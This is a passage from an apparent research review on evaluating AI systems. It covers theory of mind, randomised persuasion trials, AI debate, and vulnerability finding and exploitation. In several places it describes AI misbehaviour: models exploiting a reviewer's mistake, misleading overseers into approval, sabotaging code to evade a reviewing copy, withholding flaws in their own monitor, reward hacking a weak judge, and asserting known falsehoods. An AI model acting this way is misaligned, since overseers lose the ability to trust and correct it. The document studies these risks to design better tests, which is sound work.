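These results are evidence that better scores on story tests don't automatically make a model more useful, but a model's theory of mind may still help the people it works with. Gong and colleagues suggest that the models may already have had enough theory of mind for most of the tasks, and a mathematics problem requires little insight into the person asking. None of the tasks measured whether a model would notice and correct a supervisor's mistake.

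### What would separate the two uses

None of these tests separates the protective use of theory of mind from the harmful one. The false-belief tasks measure an inference that both uses require. Slater and colleagues come closest, because they score true and false beliefs separately, but the models they tested were following instructions. To separate the uses, evaluators would have to let a model detect someone's mistake and then observe how it responds without instructions.

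The reviewer who thinks all the tests passed would make a suitable scenario. The evaluation would need several parts:

- A separate copy of the model sees the same material and says what the reviewer believes. This measures whether the model can detect the mistake, without alerting the copy under test.
- In half the cases, the mistake helps the model finish its assigned task. In the other half, it makes no difference to the task.
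- In some further cases the reviewer is right, so that a model can't score well by issuing warnings indiscriminately.
- Evaluators score what the reviewer believes at the end. A reply that is true but leaves the mistake in place counts as a failure.

Invented results for three models show what this would add:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects the mistake when asked | 90 per cent | 90 per cent | 50 per cent |
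| Corrects it when it makes no difference to the task | 80 per cent | 80 per cent | 45 per cent |
| Corrects it when it helps the model's task | 78 per cent | 30 per cent | 45 per cent |

A and B would score the same on an ordinary false-belief test, and a 70 per cent threshold would restrict both while exempting C. Yet A protects the reviewer best, and only B exploits the mistake. Repeating the evaluation after training that improves theory of mind would show whether protection or exploitation had increased more.

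Evaluation awareness could also distort these results. Slater and colleagues saw no sign that it had affected theirs, but their models had no incentive to mislead anyone.

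## Randomised trials of AI persuasion with people

A model that understands what a reviewer believes may still be unable to change it. Researchers test that ability by having people talk to models, and most of their trials follow the same steps:

1. Each participant rates a belief, often on a scale from 0 to 100.
2. A computer randomly assigns the participant to a conversation meant to change that belief or to a control conversation about something else.
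3. The participant rates the belief again straight afterwards.
4. The researchers compare the average change in the two groups.
5. In some trials, they ask the same people again weeks or months later.

Suppose that belief falls from 60 to 50 after the persuasive conversation and from 60 to 58 after the control conversation. The effect is:

(50 − 60) − (58 − 60) = −8 points

Without the control group, the researchers would have credited the model with two points that it did not cause. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so the difference can't be due to open-minded people choosing the persuasive conversation. To compare trials that use different scales, researchers often report effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers usually vary.

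### Persuasion and manipulation

A fall of eight points could come from sound evidence or manipulation. The distinction matters for policy because OpenAI no longer tracks persuasion as a risk under its framework, while Google DeepMind has a threshold for harmful manipulation.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, discuss paltering, a form of manipulation that misleads people with true statements. For example, a car dealer palters by saying a car has had one previous owner without mentioning that the owner was a taxi firm. To catch this, an evaluator has to check whether the buyer ends up with a true belief about the car.

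Another test is whether the change in belief survives once people learn how the model produced it. Costello and colleagues came close to this test. After a model had argued for a conspiracy theory, they told participants that it had misled them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. In a later trial, conversations that had argued against a theory kept their effect after corrections. This isn't a clean test, because the correction was itself a persuasive conversation with a model, and a skilled enough model might argue people out of a sound belief in the same way.

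### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) is the best-known evidence that AI persuasion can do good. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then answered that evidence over three rounds of conversation, while a control group discussed an unrelated topic with it. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Belief in other conspiracy theories also fell. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2 per cent of the model's claims true and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

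The paper later needed correcting. Phelan reported in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the authors had told *Science* they had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. In September 2026 Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data, with 2,044 people in the main analyses. The effect's size and durability held up. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

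Other trials extend the finding to new subjects, though several come from overlapping teams. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues) reports a similar effect on one of the oldest families of conspiracy theories. *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* (Uko, 2026) describes a test on theories that were still emerging. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had affected the 2020 US election. Conversations that answered a participant's own claim reduced confidence in it more than a plain statement that the claim was wrong did. Also tailoring the arguments to the participant's values made no significant difference.

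These results are encouraging about what evidence can do, but they have limits. The participants had agreed to discuss their beliefs with a chatbot, which the most suspicious believers might refuse to do, and a 20 per cent reduction leaves most of the belief in place.

### The same skill in the service of falsehood

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested whether models can promote conspiracy theories as effectively as they refute them. In four trials, 3,996 Americans each named a theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned the model to argue for or against it. The table gives the average movement towards the model's side, in points out of 100.

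| Model | Arguing against the theory | Arguing for the theory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 12.1 | 13.6 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 12.9 | 11.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | 11.0 | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.1 | 23.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 25.3 | 16.1 |
| Grok 4 | 18.5 | 20.9 |

Most of the models could strengthen or weaken people's belief in a theory. In the first trial, people even rated the model that promoted the theory as more collaborative and its arguments as stronger. But arguing for the truth was more effective in some ways. In the same trial, 16 per cent of people changed their belief by at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7 per cent when it argued for it. In the last trial, arguments against a theory also had a much larger effect on what people said they would post on social media.

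Instructing the model to be accurate cut the harmful effect by about two-thirds and left the helpful effect roughly unchanged. Part of the reduction came from conversations in which the model stopped promoting the theory, and in many of these it ended up arguing against it. When it did promote the theory, it kept 64 per cent of the standard model's effect, apparently by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out context. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote theories, even though its instructions allowed it to invent evidence, and belief fell by 14 points among the people assigned to hear it argue for one. A persuasion test that used only true conclusions would have missed this difference between GPT-5.2 and the other models.

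*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that models were equally persuasive when arguing for true and false answers if people were unsure, but less persuasive when arguing for false ones if people were already confident of the truth. However, participants gave only 21 per cent of their initial answers with at least 90 per cent confidence, and 45 per cent of those answers were wrong. Confidence is therefore weak protection against false arguments unless it is well calibrated.

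### Why volume persuades

The strongest evidence about how persuasive models have become comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Across four trials, 6,923 people had text conversations with a leading model or a human persuader, without being told which. Three of the trials concerned British policy questions. The human persuaders included elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four of whom were world champions. The debaters chose the questions and were paid to research them for about eight hours, and the best persuaders could win £1,000.

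| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, compared with a control chat |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI models | About 13 to 14 points |

The coaching let the debaters practise against the model that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. This narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The models normally wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, the models did no better than the coached debaters.

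The limits also cut the number of checkable claims the models made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in how far opinion moved, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 per cent. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants thought the persuader had made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

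This helps to explain why *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) found that methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. If listeners respond to the number of claims and can't screen out the false ones, a model can become more persuasive by adding doubtful claims when it runs out of good ones. The trade-off isn't inevitable, since GPT-4o refuted conspiracy theories about as well when instructed to be accurate. But if a developer trains a model to persuade without measuring its accuracy, its accuracy will probably fall.

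The effect extended to behaviour. In the fourth trial, Claude Opus 4.6 and canvassers from a British fundraising firm asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity the firm had raised money for over seven years. The model raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control group, and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

Most of the change didn't last. When the researchers asked people about the policy questions again five to ten months later, the models' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months. A short-lived effect can still matter if one wrong decision is enough to cause harm.

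### Giving the persuader an opponent

Debate is a proposed oversight method that uses models' persuasive skill to help the overseer. Two models argue for different answers, and a judge who knows less than either picks one. Researchers usually compare debate with a single adviser, whom they assign to argue for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), judges answered questions about science-fiction stories that only the models could read. The models could quote from a story, and software marked the genuine quotations. Human judges were right 60 per cent of the time without help, 78 per cent when one model advised them and 88 per cent when two models debated.

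Khan and colleagues then made the models more persuasive, for instance by generating several arguments and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. This raised the judge's accuracy when two models debated but lowered it when a single model advised the judge. Greater persuasiveness helped debaters more when they defended the right answer than when they defended the wrong one, presumably because an opponent could quote the story against a false account. A lone adviser with the wrong answer had no opponent to do this. The judges in this part of the study were also models, so it didn't show that more persuasive debaters make people more accurate.

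Two later studies tested people on factual claims about the real world. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* used claims about COVID-19, and Carro and colleagues used ten little-known scientific and technological developments.

| Study | Accuracy before and after a single adviser | Accuracy before and after a debate |
|---|---|---|
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) | 61.4 to 60.0 per cent | 63.2 to 70.1 per cent |
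| Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* | 51.3 to 48.8 per cent | 41.3 to 57.6 per cent |

The gain in the second study looks large partly because the researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a wrong belief about the topic. After the debate, the human judges were still only slightly more accurate than random guessing. When the researchers asked a related question instead of the one debated, accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, a change that was not statistically significant.

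Several other experiments found little or no benefit from debate. In 2022 Parrish and colleagues found that short debates didn't help people answer hard reading questions. In 2024 Kenton and colleagues found weak or mixed effects when AI judges could see the same information as the debaters. This suggests that some of the gain in studies like Khan's came from debaters supplying text the judge lacked.

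Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate works. One model proposed an answer to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged. Debate helped in three of five pairings, where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and judges checked much less once a critic had responded, summarising its objections instead. Later rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. With only five pairings, these conditions are a hypothesis, but a developer could test them before relying on debate.

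Training adds the further risk that a model learns to exploit a weak judge, as OpenAI's model did in the work on confessions. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. Without an opponent, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With a critic trained alongside it, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. At first, however, the critic won almost every time by writing at length, and debate worked only after the researchers limited it to 150 words. Volume had misled the judge, much as it had moved opinion in the trials with people.

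### Covert persuasion in ordinary use

In most trials, researchers pay people to have the persuasive conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built one that could search the web and help with everyday tasks, and let participants get used to it for four weeks. They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks:

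- One group used a version with secret instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.
- A second group used an unmodified version.
- A third group also used the unmodified version, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a vote on a monthly payment of $1,500, these effects would equal shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The 1-point shift could be due to chance.

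The covert version had few opportunities to discuss basic income and did so in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations. 40 per cent of its users never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. This rarity only partly explains why the covert version had a smaller effect. Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.068 standard deviations for people who received at least one covert argument because of their assignment, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

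Timing probably accounts for some of the remaining gap. People who had the open conversation rated their views immediately afterwards, while many people in the covert group had last read an argument days or weeks before. Among people who had an opening for the subject in the final 24 hours, the covert version had an effect of 0.099 standard deviations, though this comparison was not fully randomised. Given how much the changes in opinion faded in Hackenburg and colleagues' trials, the effect of the open conversation might also have been much smaller after a few months.

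Participants partly noticed the covert campaign. They rated the chatbot slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it or recommend it. A company that tried to persuade harder would therefore risk losing users, and outside auditors could look for the bias by comparing the chatbot's answers over time.

### What separates the helpful results from the harmful ones

The size of the effect doesn't separate them, but four other features might, and evaluators could measure each of them.

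Evaluators can have a model argue for true and false conclusions, then subtract its persuasive effect for the false ones from its effect for the true ones. By this measure, standard GPT-4o had a 1-point advantage when arguing for true conclusions, and instructing it to be accurate raised this to 6.4 points. Evaluators would also need to fact-check the individual claims and test what listeners ended up believing, since a model can mislead people using only true claims (paltering).

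Telling people that a model is trying to persuade them seems to do little to make it less persuasive. In the basic income trial, open argument was far more effective than covert argument, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that labelling messages as AI-generated doesn't reduce their effect. The main value of disclosure may be that it gives people the chance to leave the conversation or seek another opinion.

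A developer can compare how accurate a judge is when one model argues alone and when a second model argues against it. If the opponent improves the judge's accuracy less as the models become more persuasive, debate is becoming less useful as a safeguard.

The quotation tool in Khan and colleagues' experiment let judges confirm some of what they read. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study in which people put more trust in a more conversational chatbot, even when it was badly wrong. Verification tools helped restore their scepticism. Evaluators could give reviewers such tools and count how often the reviewers use them, since Elasky's judges sometimes stopped checking.

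These are mostly features of the setting or of the model's propensities. A developer could improve all four without making the model less able to change people's minds.

### Severe harm

A short trial can miss severe harm because such harm is rare. If nobody in a trial of *n* people suffers a given harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence. For a trial of 7,000 people, roughly the size of Hackenburg and colleagues' study, that is 0.043 per cent, or about 430 in every million users. No ethics committee would let researchers try to produce the worst outcomes, so trials use substitutes such as opinions on policy and donations of up to £1. A model that raises 21 pence for charity may not be able to persuade someone to hand over their savings or a password.

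Averages also don't show how much the most affected people changed. A shift of 12 points might mean that everyone moved 12 points, or that one person in five moved 60 and the rest didn't move. The second case is more worrying if the belief could lead someone to act dangerously. Trials of a single conversation don't measure the effect of months of contact with a chatbot that a person trusts. The basic income trial lasted longer, but its model had instructions to be unobtrusive.

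The trials are especially poor guides to whether a model could mislead an overseer into giving approval. Covert persuasion had little effect in ordinary use partly because the subject seldom came up. But a reviewer's job is to read the model's case for its own work, so the model always has an opportunity to persuade. It also needs to convince only one or two people, and only until they approve something. On the other hand, reviewers have expertise, records to consult and a reason to be suspicious, which most trial participants lack. A more informative trial would have professional reviewers work with a model for several weeks, mix some false cases among the sound ones, and count how many of each the reviewers approved.

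## Code understanding: benchmark results and use in the field

Code understanding is easier to check than persuasion because a reviewer can run the program and see what it does, as well as weigh the model's argument for it. There is also more evidence of code understanding from outside the laboratory, because companies and criminals already use models to look for flaws in software.

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a program do things its owner doesn't want, and an exploit is a working way to take advantage of one. Attackers and defenders both have to find a vulnerability and confirm that it is real, but their work differs after that.

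| | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Needs to find every serious flaw | Needs one usable flaw |
| Confirmation | Checks that the flaw is real before asking anyone to fix it | Checks that the flaw is real before relying on it |
| Next step | Writes a fix that leaves the rest of the program working | Develops an exploit |
| Last step | Gets users to install the fix | Uses the exploit before they do |

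Even skill at writing exploits helps defenders, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic offered only to selected organisations in April 2026. It attributes the model's low rate of false alarms partly to its skill at writing exploits. Training that skill away would probably leave defenders with more false reports to check.

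Attackers have an advantage because one flaw can be enough. Suppose a program has 20 flaws and an attacker has a 50 per cent chance of finding each one, independently of the others. If defenders fix 18, the attacker still has a 75 per cent chance of finding at least one of the remaining two (1 − 0.5²). If they fix 19, the chance is 50 per cent. Defenders do better than this if both sides use similar models, because similar models tend to find the same flaws. The attacker is then likely to miss the flaws that the defenders missed.

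### Reviewing code written by models

Models can write code faster than people can read it, so developers use other models to review it. In 2024 McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI published an early study of this, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They had contractors insert subtle mistakes into code that a model had written, and trained a critic model to point out such mistakes. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the critic's comments to those of human reviewers 63 per cent of the time. The critic also caught more bugs than paid reviewers, but it sometimes described problems that didn't exist. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and raised fewer false alarms.

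False alarms matter more when the reviewer is looking for something rare, such as deliberate sabotage. Suppose a model makes 10,000 changes to a company's software and sabotages 10 of them. A reviewing model that catches 90 per cent of the sabotage and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the sound changes will raise about 109 alarms, only 9 of them real. Staff who check a dozen alarms to find each real one may stop checking carefully. If the reviewing model wrongly flagged only 0.1 per cent of sound changes, about half its alarms would be real.

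A model that sabotages code could also choose flaws that it expects the reviewer to miss, especially if the reviewer is a copy of itself. The contractors in the critic study had no such insight into the critic, so its success in catching their mistakes is weak evidence of how well it would catch sabotage by a capable model. The same is true of the larger measurements since made in security work, where the flaws are mostly accidental or planted by people.

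### The AI Cyber Challenge

In August 2025 DARPA, a research agency of the US Defense Department, held the final of a two-year competition for systems that find and fix vulnerabilities without human help. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) report that seven systems ran for about 143 hours on real open-source programs, each with a budget of $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models. The scored tasks contained 63 planted vulnerabilities, most of which the organisers wrote for the competition so that models could not have memorised them.

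The scoring reflected how much work each submission would save a software developer. A fix earned 3 to 6 points and had to leave the program working, while proof that a flaw existed earned only 1 or 2. The penalty for inaccuracy was fairly small. A system that was right only half the time on a task lost 6 per cent of its points for that task, although it could lose more by linking findings that did not belong together.

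Together, the systems found 54 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities and fixed 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). That is 86 per cent found and 68 per cent fixed, up from 37 and 25 per cent in the semifinal a year earlier. The systems submitted fixes in 45 minutes on average, at a cost of about $152 per task. These totals combine seven systems, so a company using only one should expect to catch fewer flaws.

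The systems also found 18 real vulnerabilities that nobody had planted. CyberScoop reported that they fixed 11 of the 12 in Java programs but none of the 6 in C programs. On the planted flaws, they had done about equally well in both languages. Six is a small sample, but the difference suggests that success with planted flaws may overstate how well a system will repair real ones.

The results also depended on much more than the language models. Trail of Bits, which came second, avoided the most advanced reasoning models. It broke the work into small steps and used mid-range models only where conventional tools fell short. An evaluator who tested those models on their own could therefore have underestimated what a skilled team would do with them.

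### Project Glasswing

Anthropic (2026) launched Project Glasswing in April with partners that included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. The project was meant to let defenders use Mythos Preview on important software before attackers had anything similar. About 50 organisations took part at first, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in June.

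By late May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs and considered the model's false-alarm rate lower than human testers'.

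Anthropic also used its models to scan open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. A public dashboard from Anthropic (2026) gives the totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates produced by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
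| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

The stages don't form a single sequence, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports straight to maintainers without an outside review. About 12 per cent of all reported flaws had been fixed. In the AI Cyber Challenge, the systems fixed about 80 per cent of the planted flaws they found. The difference is partly because many of the reports were recent. But a fix in the competition only had to pass the organisers' tests, while a maintainer has to understand the report, decide whether it matters, and release a fix that won't break other people's software. In May, Anthropic put the average time to fix a serious flaw at two weeks, and some maintainers had asked the company to slow down.

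The outside firms confirmed 94.2 per cent of the findings they reviewed, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix. The firms also reviewed the most serious-looking findings first, so they may confirm a smaller share of the rest. The figure would not apply to a search for sabotage, which is presumably much rarer than accidental flaws in old software.

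Severity ratings were less reliable. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared ratings about five months into the project. Among flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, while the maintainers gave 51.3 per cent such a rating. In May, the outside firms had likewise confirmed only 62.4 per cent of Mythos Preview's high or critical ratings. A count of severe flaws based on Claude's ratings should therefore be reduced by about 40 per cent.

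Garrity, who works for a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, also found that the dashboard listed 421 fixed flaws while Anthropic's detailed ledger listed 202. He doubted the high confirmation rate because the ledger had more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed ones. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because a withdrawn finding may still describe a real flaw. Anthropic marks a finding as withdrawn if it duplicates a known issue or if someone edits its details.

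Organisations fixed vulnerabilities much faster in code they owned, because they could change it without waiting for a volunteer maintainer. In May, Anthropic reported that business customers had used Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on general sale, to fix over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks.

### Exploiting flaws and finding them

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can develop exploits, to judge how far Mythos Preview had advanced. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some observers had thought the two models were similar because testers had used an earlier version of Mythos Preview, and because both models scored close to the maximum on several benchmarks.

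Epoch AI found no benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in source code that was still hard enough to separate the leading models, so it used the number of severe vulnerabilities that 21 organisations had published. The total was 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above in May. However, Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits for using its models in the project, so the increase could come from a better model, from much more searching with a model no better than its predecessors, or from both.

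Curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, is a harder test because people and other AI tools had already searched its code thoroughly. Mythos Preview reported five vulnerabilities in it. Garrity reports that one was a real vulnerability of low severity, one was an ordinary bug, and three were false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. AISLE, a security start-up, reported that some small open models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had publicised. Recognising a known flaw is easier than searching a whole program for a new one, so this doesn't show that the small models would have found the vulnerabilities unaided.

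Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a clear advance in exploiting flaws, but that its practical gain in finding them was uncertain. This does not necessarily mean the model helped attackers more, because Epoch AI also found that it raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better than its predecessors, though maintainers still found its ratings too high. Defenders already had more reports than they could check, so improving the quality of reports may be worth more to them than increasing the number.

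Benchmarks give a developer much less information about this defensive value. Only one benchmark in Epoch AI's index was explicitly about defence, so a developer who relied on the index would see offensive ability rise but little of the accompanying benefit.

Models' scores on offensive cyber tests have kept rising. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated network in every completed run. The network had stronger security controls than AISI's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, so the result measures the models' capabilities, not what the public can get them to do.

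### Attacks in the field

Attacks did not immediately rise along with these scores. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported that in September 2026 software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable increase in attacks. In early November, the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents, but experts had still not seen exploitation increase in line with the number of flaws being found (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

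On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining security testing software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. This made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. None of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and standard security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. The attacks were also easy to detect, although the NCSC warned that this might change.

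The two November statements are compatible, because the first was about exploitation on the scale of the newly discovered flaws and the second was about attackers using AI against familiar weaknesses. Some of those attackers may have already been active and only changed their tools, so AI-assisted attacks could rise without an equal rise in attacks overall.

AISI's tests show what the strongest models can do, with their safeguards off, against a well-protected network, while the NCSC's findings show what attackers found worthwhile, which was mostly to use weaker and cheaper models against organisations that had neglected basic precautions. Even the strongest models often succeed by simple means. Over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, most of them by basic methods. A threshold based on a model's ability to develop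 difficult exploits would do little about attacks that don't require that ability.

David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that attackers can automate more freely because an attack either works or it doesn't, which gives an AI system a clear signal of success. Defensive work often has no such signal, and a mistake can shut down the system being protected, so a person has to approve each action and answer for it. This argument also helps explain why automated repair did so well in the AI Cyber Challenge, where the organisers supplied a clear measure of success and no business depended on the software.

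### What a head start is worth

Anthropic argues that defenders should get access first so they can fix flaws before attackers have a model that can find and exploit them. This argument is strongest if attackers' later models would have found the same flaws. Mozilla's 271 fixes would then have removed many of the openings those models could find in Firefox.

For open-source software, the time available may be too short. If the outside firms did all their reviewing after the project began in April, they reviewed about 920 findings a month on average. On 2 November, about 28,400 candidates had been neither reviewed nor sent directly to maintainers. At the same pace, reviewing them would take about two and a half years, even if the models found nothing more. Reviewing the most serious findings first reduces the danger faster than the backlog shrinks, and many of the candidates may be duplicates.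 Still, a growing list of unfixed flaws is itself a risk, because an attacker who stole it would not need to search for them.

Other developers may catch up much sooner than that. Lawfare cites an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, a freely available Chinese model released in January 2026. On structured cybersecurity tasks, it was competitive with leading American models that were about two months old or less. It was weaker at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, so a head start in those skills probably lasts longer, but defenders can't count on it lasting for years.

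A head start in finding new flaws also does little against the attacks the NCSC described, which used weaknesses that organisations could already have fixed. Those organisations would gain more from help with installing updates and securing accounts than from early access to a stronger model. A fix protects only the people who install it, and the dashboard's count of fixed flaws doesn't measure how many do.

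The evidence therefore supports early access most strongly for defenders who own their code and can update it quickly. No comparison shows how many attacks Project Glasswing has prevented. The lack of a surge during the summer may reflect a successful head start, the time attackers take to adopt new tools, or both.

An AI developer's own monitoring software is close to the best case for defensive use, because the developer can fix flaws immediately and decide when a new model gets access to the systems the software protects. But the strongest model available to search for flaws may be the one the software is meant to monitor, and it could deliberately leave some unreported. To test for this, the developer could plant equally difficult flaws in the monitoring software and in unrelated programs, then compare how many the model reports in each. If it reported 90 per cent of the flaws in a billing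 program but only 60 per cent of those in its own monitor, the developer would have reason to suspect that it was withholding some. Equal rates would be less informative, since the model might have recognised the planted flaws as a test.

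## Training experiments that try to keep the useful side and remove the risky one

If developers could train a model to report flaws in monitoring software and never exploit them, they would have less need for a threshold on code understanding. Researchers have started to test how far the two behaviors can be separated. The easiest evidence to gather comes from comparing existing models. If a safety score always rises with general ability across these models, a better score may only mean that the model is more capable.

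### Which safety scores rise with general ability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, made this comparison for 26 chat models. They put each model's results on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning on a common scale. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, then gave them the weights that best capture how the models differ. A model's capability score is the weighted sum:

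capability = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*₁₂

Here each *z* is a rescaled test result and each *w* is its weight. This one number accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the results. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. This correlation runs from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (identical orders). Capability tests correlated with each other at 0.675 on average, so a safety benchmark that correlates this strongly with capability measures little else.

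The table shows some of the results. A higher score always means a safer model.

| Measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Resisting jailbreak prompts written by people | −0.31 |
| Avoiding ethical violations in text adventure games | −0.53 |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
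| Lacking hazardous knowledge of cybersecurity | −0.86 |

More capable models were better at recognising moral considerations but more sycophantic. Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on tests of knowledge tend to rise with capability while scores on tests of propensity may not, though they warn against relying on that distinction without measuring it. Hazardous cybersecurity knowledge also grew with capability, so ordinary development had not separated the two.

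How closely calibration tracked accuracy across models depended on the measure. The Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.955, while a measure of calibration error alone correlated at 0.20. The Brier score is the sum of calibration error and a term that shrinks as a model's answers become more reliably right or wrong. The overconfident model in the ten-question example had a Brier score of 0.225, of which 0.025 came from miscalibration and 0.20 from the other term. A developer could therefore report a better Brier score without improving calibration.

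These correlations reflect how developers trained models up to 2024, and training can change them. For instance, sycophancy had grown with capability, but in June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6.

Models can also become more knowledgeable without becoming more honest. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tests whether a model under pressure will contradict what it otherwise states as its belief. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.1 outperformed its predecessor on most capability tests but was less honest on MASK. It recognised in its reasoning that some claims were false, such as that the moon landing was faked, but asserted them when it was instructed to and judged the harm to be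 low.

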